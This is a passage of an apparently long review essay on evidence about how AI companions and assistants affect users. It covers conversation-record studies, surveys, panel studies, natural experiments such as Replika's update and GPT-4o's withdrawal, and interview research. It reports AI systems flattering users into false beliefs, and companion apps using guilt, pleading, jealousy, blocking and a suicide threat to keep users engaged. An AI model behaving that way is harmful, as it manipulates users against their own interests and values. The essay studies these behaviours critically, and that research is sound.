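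The classifiers' results were consistent with what users said about themselves. Among roughly 400 people who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotional use in their conversations. They had chosen to answer a pop-up survey, so they may not be typical.

Voice conversations in the records were also more emotional than text conversations, but voice may not have been the cause. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the randomised trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, where participants couldn't choose between voice and text, there was no clear difference of this kind. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, which would explain the difference in the records.

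Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group, and the records can't show why.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 for signs that Claude was leading people away from reality or from their own values. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values.

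Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. She might know that it is a forest and care about it, but give in to pressure from the AI to put the economy first. Or she might keep both her beliefs and her values but let the AI write a public comment that doesn't express them. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS.

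A person's values are rarely clear from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's position, which carries that potential even if the doctor acts well, because the doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Disempowerment becomes *actual* when, for example, a user acts on a false belief or regrets sending a message the AI wrote.

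| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI supports false or doubtful beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | User leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | User leaves value-laden decisions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so it isn't a fraction of the severe cases. Moderate cases appear to be several times as common as severe ones. The researchers grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, while severe cases made up 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140.

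The rates also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Claude's sycophancy showed a similar pattern in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

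In the conversations involving distorted beliefs, Claude agreed with what users already suspected more often than it made things up, which was rare. Users then built on its agreement. Some came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and ended relationships or confronted people. Most of them expressed no regret, but it was common among users who had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives, some of whom later wrote "It wasn't me".

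Such remarks are good evidence that something went wrong, but weaker evidence that Claude caused it. A man who already thinks his neighbours are spying on him may look for an AI that agrees, and he might have confronted them anyway. But a woman who sends Claude's exact words to an ex-partner has acted differently because of Claude, though she might have written something just as regrettable herself.

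Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, because many people never return to tell Claude what happened. That is reasonable if the classifier missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. But at rates as low as 0.018%, a tiny false positive rate could account for much of the total. The published margin of error, 0.016% to 0.021%, covers only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes.

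More than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is weaker evidence that the severe ratings are accurate, because an error of one level can rate a moderate case as severe. The classifier also flagged some conversations by mistake. The researchers wanted to find users who treated Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but the second most common pattern in the flagged conversations was users who wanted Claude to call them master.

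Disempowerment was more common when users showed stronger attachment to Claude. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, attachment and treating Claude as an authority were the two factors most strongly associated with actual disempowerment. This fits the idea that a closer bond gives an AI more influence, an idea that brief experiments have hardly tested. But attached users may also have longer conversations, with more time to mention what they did. And because the same model rated both attachment and disempowerment, a conversation that seemed worrying in one respect may have been rated higher in the other.

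### Do users like these conversations?

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher rate of thumbs up than average.

Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, those in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, but those with distorted value judgements or actions were rated much lower. This makes sense because someone who has just sent a disastrous message knows it went badly, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may feel grateful.

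The ratings don't show that users would have disliked a more careful reply, because nobody saw two versions of the same conversation, and people who rate Claude may differ from those who don't. Still, a company that trained its AI simply to earn thumbs up could end up encouraging these conversations. The researchers used 360 invented situations, designed to elicit disempowering replies, to test a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were, so the model didn't appreciably favour them, as users seemed to, or discourage them.

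Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly around June 2025. This may be because Claude changed or because people became more willing to confide in it. Claude may also have made fewer basic errors, so that fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated.

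### When users say goodbye

Companies that earn money from companion apps through advertising or subscriptions have a reason to keep users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of conversation records, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

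The researchers then tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They call these "real farewells" in the paper's abstract, although no real users were saying goodbye to the apps.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

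These replies came from new accounts or fresh conversations, so the pleading didn't depend on a long relationship with the user. It's less clear that the companies intended the pleading. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character such as a possessive vampire may plead because someone wrote him to be possessive. The test also can't show how a companion behaves after a year.

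To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. Each person got either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep talking for up to 10 minutes. The table's middle column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies found in the apps. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

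| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | | 16 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
| Pressing the user to answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
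| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested |

Every tactic tested kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. The most effective was the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who got this reply sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye. According to the abstract, manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, though people stayed only 82 seconds longer.

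This is much stronger evidence of influence than conversation records can provide, because the researchers randomised the reply and observed what people did. The baseline is also useful to a company or a regulator, since it is the same chatbot without the manipulation. But participants said goodbye because the study told them to, and may have had no pressing reason to leave. People who do have one, such as a parent who has to collect a child from school, might be harder to delay.

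The hint about "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to argue. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. One participant kept reassuring a chatbot that said it feared being left alone.

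In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint about "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so appeals to curiosity don't seem to require much of a bond. Appeals to guilt might, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge. We can't infer from a 10-minute difference in conversation length how "I need you" would affect someone like Abbey, who considers herself married to her companion.

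In a final experiment on whether such tactics put users off, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange from an imaginary app. They were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it when it claimed to need the user or refused to let them go. The hint about "one more thing", which had kept people longest, was one of the least off-putting tactics and had no significant effect on either response.

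### Testing the AI without a user

De Freitas and colleagues first recorded how apps behave and then tested how that behaviour affects people. Many tests of AI only record behaviour. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents 368 messages that a lonely or affectionate user might write, such as "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me". The researchers based the messages on 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship and used language models to write most of the text.

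A model answers each message once, and another model, Qwen-3, rates the answer for signs of eight behaviours. Four encourage companionship: flattery or excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four set boundaries, for instance by recommending a professional or pointing out that the AI is a program.

All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. The models rarely presented themselves as better than people. The two commercial models had different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 often set boundaries when users expressed love or friendship but seldom when they disclosed a vulnerability such as depression, whereas OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with vulnerable users. These models are now old, so the ranking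 is little help in choosing a chatbot today.

INTIMA measures behaviour that may influence people. No person reads the replies, so the test can't show that anyone became more attached or saw less of their friends. It also labels some ordinary good manners, such as "I'm really glad to hear that", as encouraging companionship, though the phrase might only make a reply pleasant to read. A model could get a better score by reminding every user that it is software, but many users of companion apps already know that and feel attached anyway.

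A test with one message and one reply also can't capture anything that builds up over time. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the INTIMA labels to longer conversations in which a simulated person gradually discloses more. It takes the majority rating from three AI judges instead of using just one, which makes the scores less dependent on a single judge's quirks. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. But three language models may make the same mistakes, and the person in the conversation is still simulated.

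### The edge of the chat window

If Chris Smith told Sol that he had paid off a debt, OpenAI's records would contain his statement, but not his bank balance or his partner's opinion of the change. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't even see whether a user came back the next day. They want future studies to interview people and follow them across conversations.

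The records also lack a comparison group, since everyone in them used the AI. Anthropic found that people's language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of emotional conversations. Claude may have helped, but people also tend to begin by describing a problem, and their language might also become calmer over the course of a letter to a friend or a diary entry. A company could create a comparison group by randomly changing the AI for some users. OpenAI's researchers argue that people should consent to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing beforehand, which is one reason they recruited volunteers for their trial.

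Companies also decide who can study the records and what to look for. Anthropic's 2025 study left out delusions and extreme use, although Sharma and colleagues later examined both delusions and dependence. Anthropic's researchers published the finding about thumbs up even though it is awkward for the company, which is a reason to take their work seriously. Both companies have released the wording of their classifiers, so outsiders can use the same questions on other conversations, but they can't check the companies' results against the original conversations.

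To get around this lack of access, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents from cases of alleged harm by chatbots, and exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). The project has not yet reported results. Court documents can show how a relationship developed over months and what happened outside the chat, but they rarely cover chatbots that helped people. Testing with simulated users avoids exposing anyone to harm and lets researchers run the same user with two different chatbots, which would provide the missing comparison. Researchers would still have to show that real people respond as the simulated users do.

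## Surveys, panels and sudden changes to AI products

Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 British adults in their four-week trial about their existing habits before giving anyone an AI to talk to. In the previous 12 months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% who did so daily. These figures measure what people do of their own accord, but not how it affects them.

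The 2024 definition of a synthetic relationship requires a continuing association, but the 33% includes anyone who asked ChatGPT for comfort just once. Weekly and daily users are better candidates, and together they make up at most 12% of adults. Even that may be slightly high, because although the sample matched the British population on census characteristics, everyone in it had volunteered to talk to an AI, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought company or support from one.

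Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They asked about social use of chatbots, including for advice on life decisions, over the previous four months. In each round, between 26% and 30% of people reported some social use, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). Kirk and colleagues also mention reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI for companionship.

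| Who or what | What counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | Company, social interaction or emotional support from any AI | Past year | 33% |
| British adults | The same | Weekly | 8% |
| British adults | The same | Daily | 4% |
| British adults | The same, from a companion app | Past year | Probably under 2% |
| Adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia | Social use of chatbots, including life advice | Past four months | 26% to 30% |
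| American teenagers | AI companionship | Not stated | Up to 70% |
| Messages to ChatGPT | Relationships or personal reflection | | 1.9% |

The figure for companion app use is an inference. Kirk and colleagues report that 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship. The 68% must be a share of the people who had sought company or support from AI, since only 33% of the sample had. If the 5% is a share of the same group, fewer than 2% of British adults had used a companion app for this. A survey covering only such apps would then give a figure one-twentieth the size of the 33%.

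Age explains part of the high figure for teenagers. In the British sample, the odds of using AI in this way fell by about 2% with each year of age. At that rate, if 30% of 50-year-olds used AI this way, about 44% of 20-year-olds would. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the countries and the survey questions. A survey that counts every teenager who has ever tried a chatbot character will get a much higher number than one that counts only those who talk to the same character every week.

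The last row comes from an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite. It is compatible with the 33% because someone who confides in ChatGPT on Sunday evening and uses it for work all week sends mostly work messages. Replika had more than 30 million users by August 2024, but such company totals usually include people who tried an app once and left.

### Companions that help and assistants that comfort

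Counting companion app users would be enough if people used each product only for its advertised purpose. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) tested this by surveying 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who had used their chatbot for at least a month, for more than three hours a week. Participants ranked 16 roles by how well each described the way they treated the chatbot. The table gives the average rank for some of the roles, with 16 as the highest.

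| Role | ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

The main uses matched the companies' marketing. But Replika users ranked "assistant" as highly as "partner", and both groups ranked "advisor" near the top.

Manoli and colleagues then interviewed 15 users of each product. Nearly all used it mainly for its advertised purpose, but about half of the Replika users also got practical help from it, and about a third of the ChatGPT users also confided in it. One man began asking ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and came to rely on it for emotional support. A woman had two Replikas, one as a friend and one as a mentor, and asked the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

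A third of 15 people is only five, and the researchers chose heavy users, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary users. But together, the interviews and the British survey give us reason not to define synthetic relationships by product type. Replika users are far more likely than ChatGPT users to be looking for company, but ChatGPT has so many more users that most people who look for company from AI use a general-purpose assistant. A definition limited to companion apps would exclude most of them, including Vera, whose AI partner, Theodore, began as a calorie counter.

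The two groups in the survey also differed in ways that would distort any comparison of the products' effects. The Replika users were older and more depressed than the ChatGPT users, and had lower incomes. They also reported more loneliness, though that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

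A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can at least show what changed first. Folk and Dunn asked a panel four times over 12 months how often they had used chatbots socially and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In total, 2,149 people answered at least once.

People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who had increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that, so isolation and chatbot use may reinforce each other.

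An example with two invented people shows what this kind of analysis adds to an ordinary survey. Tom usually rates his isolation at 7 out of 10 and talks to a chatbot on 20 days a month. Priya usually rates hers at 3 and talks to one on two days. Comparing the two, chatbot use seems to go with isolation, but Tom may have been shy since childhood. With a panel, researchers can compare Tom with himself. If he talks to the chatbot on 26 days a month in spring, six more than usual, and rates his isolation at 8 in summer, one point above usual, lifelong shyness can't explain the rise, because he was just as shy when his rating was 7.

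A panel model looks for the same pattern across everyone in the study:

next isolation − usual isolation = a × (current isolation − usual isolation) + b × (current use − usual use) + remainder

The number *a* measures how long an unusually lonely spell tends to last. The number *b* shows whether unusually heavy chatbot use now predicts unusual isolation next time, after allowing for how isolated the person already feels. A matching equation predicts chatbot use from earlier isolation.

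Researchers have often used an older model, the cross-lagged panel model, which leaves out each person's usual level. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* shows that if people have stable differences, this model's estimates don't describe change within a person and can even point in the wrong direction. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* also argues against using it. But Hamaker (2023) explains in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that the model still has defenders, who argue that many psychological theories are about lasting differences between people. Folk and Dunn's finding supports a vicious circle within individuals only to the extent that their model separated changes in Tom from differences between Tom and Priya.

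Even a perfect separation would not prove that chatbots make people lonely. Comparing Tom with himself rules out causes that stay the same, but not ones that change. If he gradually became depressed, he might turn to a chatbot in spring and withdraw from his friends by summer, but he would have withdrawn without the chatbot too. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. A breakup tended to lower people's sense of social connection, but none of the events predicted more chatbot use, so these events are an unlikely explanation, although a list of events would not capture a slow depression.

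The result also depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. Chatbot use predicted later isolation when they measured it with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image that a chatbot wouldn't quickly change. That is plausible, but someone's mood that day can also easily sway their answer to a single question. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences.

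"Social use" may also combine activities with opposite effects. In an experiment by Dunn's group, people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation they needed to have were more likely to have it than people who used the AI for something unrelated. Preparing to talk to your sister and chatting to an AI instead of ringing her could both count as social use, but they probably don't affect loneliness in the same way.

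A one-time survey gave a different result. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much people used the chatbots did not directly predict how lonely they were. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness better. This is consistent with the panel, because differences between people like Tom and Priya could easily hide a small effect on each of them. The survey also included only regular users, so it couldn't compare them with non-users.

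### When a company changes the product

Panels can't establish cause, largely because people choose when to talk to a chatbot more. Occasionally a company's decision changes their use instead. This can create a natural experiment, in which something outside people's control alters their situation for reasons unrelated to them, much as random assignment would. If thousands of users lose a feature on the same day, we can rule out that each lost it because they were already becoming unhappy.

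In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and users who had treated their companion as a lover found that it would no longer take part. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared Reddit posts and comments by Replika users from before and after the change. Afterwards, users wrote more in the language of mourning and used more terms related to mental health problems. Some feared that their companion would never be its old self again. Users also mentioned refunds more often and expressed anger and disgust at the company.

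The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't establish causation. Users had no control over the update, but they did choose whether to post. Suppose 1,000 people post in a normal month and 50 of them sound sad. After the update, the same 1,000 people post in the same mood, and 500 others who had never posted before join them to mourn. The share who sound sad rises from 5% to 37%, although none of the original 1,000 has changed. The newcomers' sadness may be real, but nobody recorded how they felt before the update.

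Following the same users through the update would solve this. An even better study would compare people who had used erotic role-play with people who hadn't, since both groups would have seen the same news and read the same angry forum. De Freitas and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which users of various AI companions responded to a hypothetical change. Random assignment makes it easier to identify the cause, but people may not be good at imagining how a loss would feel.

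OpenAI caused a similar upheaval in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had grown attached to, with GPT-5. Manoli and colleagues report that after widespread complaints, OpenAI temporarily restored the old model and tried to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues quote users who mourned GPT-4o as a friend or a mother. These quotations show that some people grieved, but they can't show how common such grief was, because they come from people who chose to speak up.

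Because GPT-4o came back, its withdrawal may be a more informative natural experiment than Replika's update. If users' sleep worsened when the model disappeared and improved when it returned, an outside event would be less likely to explain the changes, because it would have had to start and end on the same dates. To test this, researchers would need records of the same people's sleep before, during and after the withdrawal.

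The effects of sudden changes to AI products are likely to be uneven. Cheong and colleagues describe an OpenAI report in which casual users were indifferent to changes in a chatbot's voice and tone, while the heaviest 1% of users wanted its voice and personality to stay consistent. An average across all users could therefore hide severe effects on a few.

The two cases also have different baselines. People who lost GPT-4o still had GPT-5, so a comparison would measure the influence of one AI relative to another. Replika's users kept their companions but could no longer do some of the things they used to do with them. Neither change shows how people would do without any AI.

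### Is grief a measure of influence?

It is tempting to treat the size of someone's grief as a measure of how much the AI had influenced them. But having an AI and losing it are different events, with different baselines:

influence of having the AI = state with it − state if they had never had it

effect of losing the AI = state after losing it − state if they had kept it

Suppose a widow rates her wellbeing at 60 out of 100 while she has an AI companion, and would have rated it at 60 if she had never installed the app. When the company shuts it down, her rating falls to 45. Losing the companion has lowered her rating by 15 points, even though having it had not raised it.

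Something like this happened on a small scale in the British trial. People with a warm AI were sadder when the conversations ended than people with a cold one, but their emotional health was no better. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely. But unlike people whose companion changes overnight, these users mostly used AI for practical tasks, had agreed to the break in advance and knew it would end.

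Grief over losing an AI companion does show that the AI affected the person's feelings, because they wouldn't be grieving if they had never had it. That counts as influence under the 2024 definition. Grief doesn't show whether the AI also changed the person's opinions, debts or friendships, or whether they were better off with it. Some of what looks like grief may also be anger at losing a feature the person paid for, since people complain bitterly even when the discontinued software is something they never loved.

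### Reddit users before and after Replika

Researchers can also study the beginning of a relationship with an AI, although people choose when to start one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" in the largest Replika forum. They collected everything these users posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first contribution to any Replika forum.

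For comparison, they collected posts by three other groups. One wrote in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and another wrote about voice assistants such as Alexa. The third had not posted about AI assistants at all, so the researchers gave each member an arbitrary date to separate "before" from "after".

People who join a Replika forum may already differ from other Reddit users, so the researchers matched them with similar people. They estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of joining the Replika group, using how often the person had posted before, which common words they had used, and how often they had expressed loneliness, depression or other distress. They then sorted everyone into narrow bands by this score and compared people within each band. They dropped users whose scores were too unusual to match, which left 1,984 Replika users.

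Matching doesn't make the groups identical, so the researchers also subtracted any change that the comparison group went through over the same period:

estimated effect = (Replika group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

This is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of posts expressing loneliness rises from 1% to 1.8% in the Replika group and from 1% to 1.2% in the comparison group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.6 percentage points. If the Replika group had started at 2% and risen to 2.8%, the estimate would be the same, because a constant difference between the groups cancels out.

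The table gives some of the estimates in percentage points, against each comparison group.

| What increased in the Replika group's posts | Against chatbot forums | Against voice assistant forums | Against no posts about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |
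| Language focused on other people | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the effects as mixed because a focus on other people may be a good sign. They also found that the Replika group's grief-related words became more intense but more pleasant, which might mean that people were working through a loss. But neither change was significant when compared with people who hadn't posted about AI.

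The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by about half a percentage point, or one extra post in 200. In a separate comparison, the relative difference in loneliness between the Replika group and the matched groups was between 63% and 106%. A small absolute increase can look alarming in relative terms if few posts expressed loneliness to begin with.

It is much less certain that Replika caused the increases. Matching can account only for what people revealed on Reddit. One of the men Manoli and colleagues interviewed had installed Replika when he was lonely after separating from his wife. If he had never mentioned the separation online, Yuan and colleagues could have matched him with a happily married man who wrote similar posts. His posts might then have become lonelier because of the separation, and the comparison would have made Replika look responsible. Difference-in-differences wouldn't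 help, because it removes only differences that stay constant. The researchers checked that the groups had been changing in similar ways beforehand, but that can't show they would have continued to do so without Replika.

The language measures add another problem. The researchers used automated classifiers to identify posts that expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts, and the classifiers were right about 90% of the time on test posts. Mistakes that were equally common before and after would mostly cancel out. But people who join a Replika forum start to write about companionship and being alone, and a classifier may mislabel even a cheerful post on those topics as lonely. The researchers analysed people's entire Reddit histories, apparently including their posts in the Replika forums, so part of the increase may reflect a change in what people wrote about rather than in how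 they felt.

A first post may also come well after first use. Someone might talk to Replika for a year before writing about it, so the "before" period would already include its influence. A particular event may also have prompted the post. Yuan and colleagues looked for Replika users in posts from January 2023 onwards, a period that includes the removal of erotic role-play. If a woman first posted that year to mourn the companion she had just lost, the study would treat her as a new user.

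## Interviews, online communities and case reports

Interviews and forum posts can reveal effects that questionnaires miss because researchers didn't think to ask about them. People describe what happened, often in order, and explain what it meant to them. However, their accounts can't show what would have happened without the AI.

### The first interviews with Replika users

For *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had befriended Replika. Marita Skjuve found the 11 men and seven women through online media such as Facebook pages for Replika users and interviewed them by phone, according to *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, published by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where she worked. The researchers interpreted the interviews using social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by gradually revealing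 more about themselves.

Most of the users had tried Replika out of curiosity. They told it more about themselves as they came to trust it, partly because it didn't judge them. Once the friendship was stable, they might talk to it less often but still value it, so measuring the bond by hours of use could have made it look as if it was weakening.

One user told Skjuve that feeling comfortable with Replika had made it easier to talk to other people, and also said, "I could never bring myself to delete it." This person would have scored well on a questionnaire about social confidence, but might also have scored high on one about dependence.

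The users thought Replika had improved their wellbeing, but people who had tried it and got bored were unlikely to be reading Facebook pages about it. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, reduced this problem by interviewing 25 users over 12 weeks, so they saw bonds fail as well as form. Most bonds formed gradually, though people differed in how soon they began to confide in Replika. Technical difficulties or unpredictable events could end the relationship. Laestadius (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, also analysed users' reports and found that the features of Replika that help people can also harm them, much as a dysfunctional human relationship can.

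### How AI romances begin and end

For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults who had been romantically involved with an AI. They recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and contacted people who had written publicly about their AI partners. Four researchers then did a thematic analysis, labelling passages in the transcripts and grouping the labels into broader themes.

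Only one of the 17 had set out to date an AI. An American woman asked ChatGPT for workout advice and ended up talking about her unhappy marriage. She later ordered wedding rings her AI partner had picked and held a ceremony. She is afraid to wear the rings around her husband because he would ask about the engraving inside.

A survey might have recorded that she was unhappily married and attached to an AI, but not which came first. In her account the unhappiness came first, which makes it less likely that the AI caused it. However, she gave this account after falling in love with the AI, and may have remembered her marriage as worse than it was.

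Some effects are clear without a control group. An American truck driver spent Valentine's Day stargazing with his AI girlfriend through a telescope connected to his phone. His human girlfriend was jealous and told him to stop buying gifts for the AI and going on dates with it. The couple couldn't have had that argument without the AI. But we would need a comparison to know whether the AI made them less happy together, since they might have argued about something else.

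Recruitment for the study produced another possible example of influence. Some people asked their AI partner whether to take part, and several then declined. If they were following its advice, the study lost some of the people most inclined to do what their companion told them.

Some of the romances ended for ordinary reasons, such as when one woman began dating a human. Others ended because of something a company or a stranger decided. One woman learned that the creator of her AI partner's character had sold it, so she wrote a story to say goodbye.

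Another participant moved his AI girlfriend to a new platform but kept the old data, because it felt as if "that body is still part of her". For *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) analysed 1,766 social media posts and interviewed 23 people, 12 of whom were in AI romances. They quote a Chinese woman who could still feel her partner's "essence" when the model changed and he began to talk differently. Neither user seems to identify the partner with the model, which fits the idea that a companion's persona and its shared record with the user matter more than the model.

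### The "My Boyfriend is AI" community

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied a Reddit community of that name with more than 27,000 members. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, grouped them by topic and had Claude classify each one. A second language model agreed with Claude only moderately, so the resulting figures are rough.

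| What the post described | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| A bond that grew out of practical use | 10.2% |
| A deliberate search for an AI companion | 6.5% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| A clear net benefit | 25.4% |
| Emotional dependency | 9.5% |
| Losing touch with reality | 4.6% |
| Avoiding human relationships | 4.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |
| Net harm | 3.0% |

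Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship rarely begins intentionally. But more than 80% of the posts fall into neither of the first two rows, presumably because they didn't mention how the relationship began. Among those that did, about three in five described an accidental start, like that of Vera, whose calorie counter became her partner. The other two in five described looking for a companion.

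The researchers also write that 71% reported no negative effects. But the largest group of posts, about a fifth of the total, consisted mainly of couple photos and other images, and posting a picture with an AI partner isn't the same as reporting that the relationship has done no harm.

The ranking adds a further bias, probably towards happy stories, since members of a community for people with AI partners are likely to upvote them. The community also bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, so the posts are a poor guide to what members believe about that.

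Individual posts can still suggest how an effect might work. A member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting because their brain was always looking for threats. They said that talking to an AI companion called Solin was restful and gave them energy to spend on human friends. If companions replace human friends for other users, the two effects could cancel out in an experiment's average.

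### Companions that resist being left

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI as young adults. They recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached people who had posted about their relationships. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats, so the thematic analysis could draw on the companions' messages as well as users' memories.

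De Freitas and colleagues tested how apps reply to a single goodbye. The young adults described similar pressure over whole relationships. When one woman tried to break up with a character on Character.ai, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't real, but the reply scared her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Another woman's companion sent jealous messages after she mentioned her human boyfriend, so she began calling him "my boy best friend" when she wrote to it. This small change in behaviour is a clear case of influence, and no standard questionnaire would have included a question about it.

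A third woman's AI boyfriend would block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships.

They conclude that companies design companions to retain users. The paywall makes this plausible, but another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. Participants also chose which excerpts to share and may have preferred the most dramatic ones.

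### Feeling guilty towards a machine

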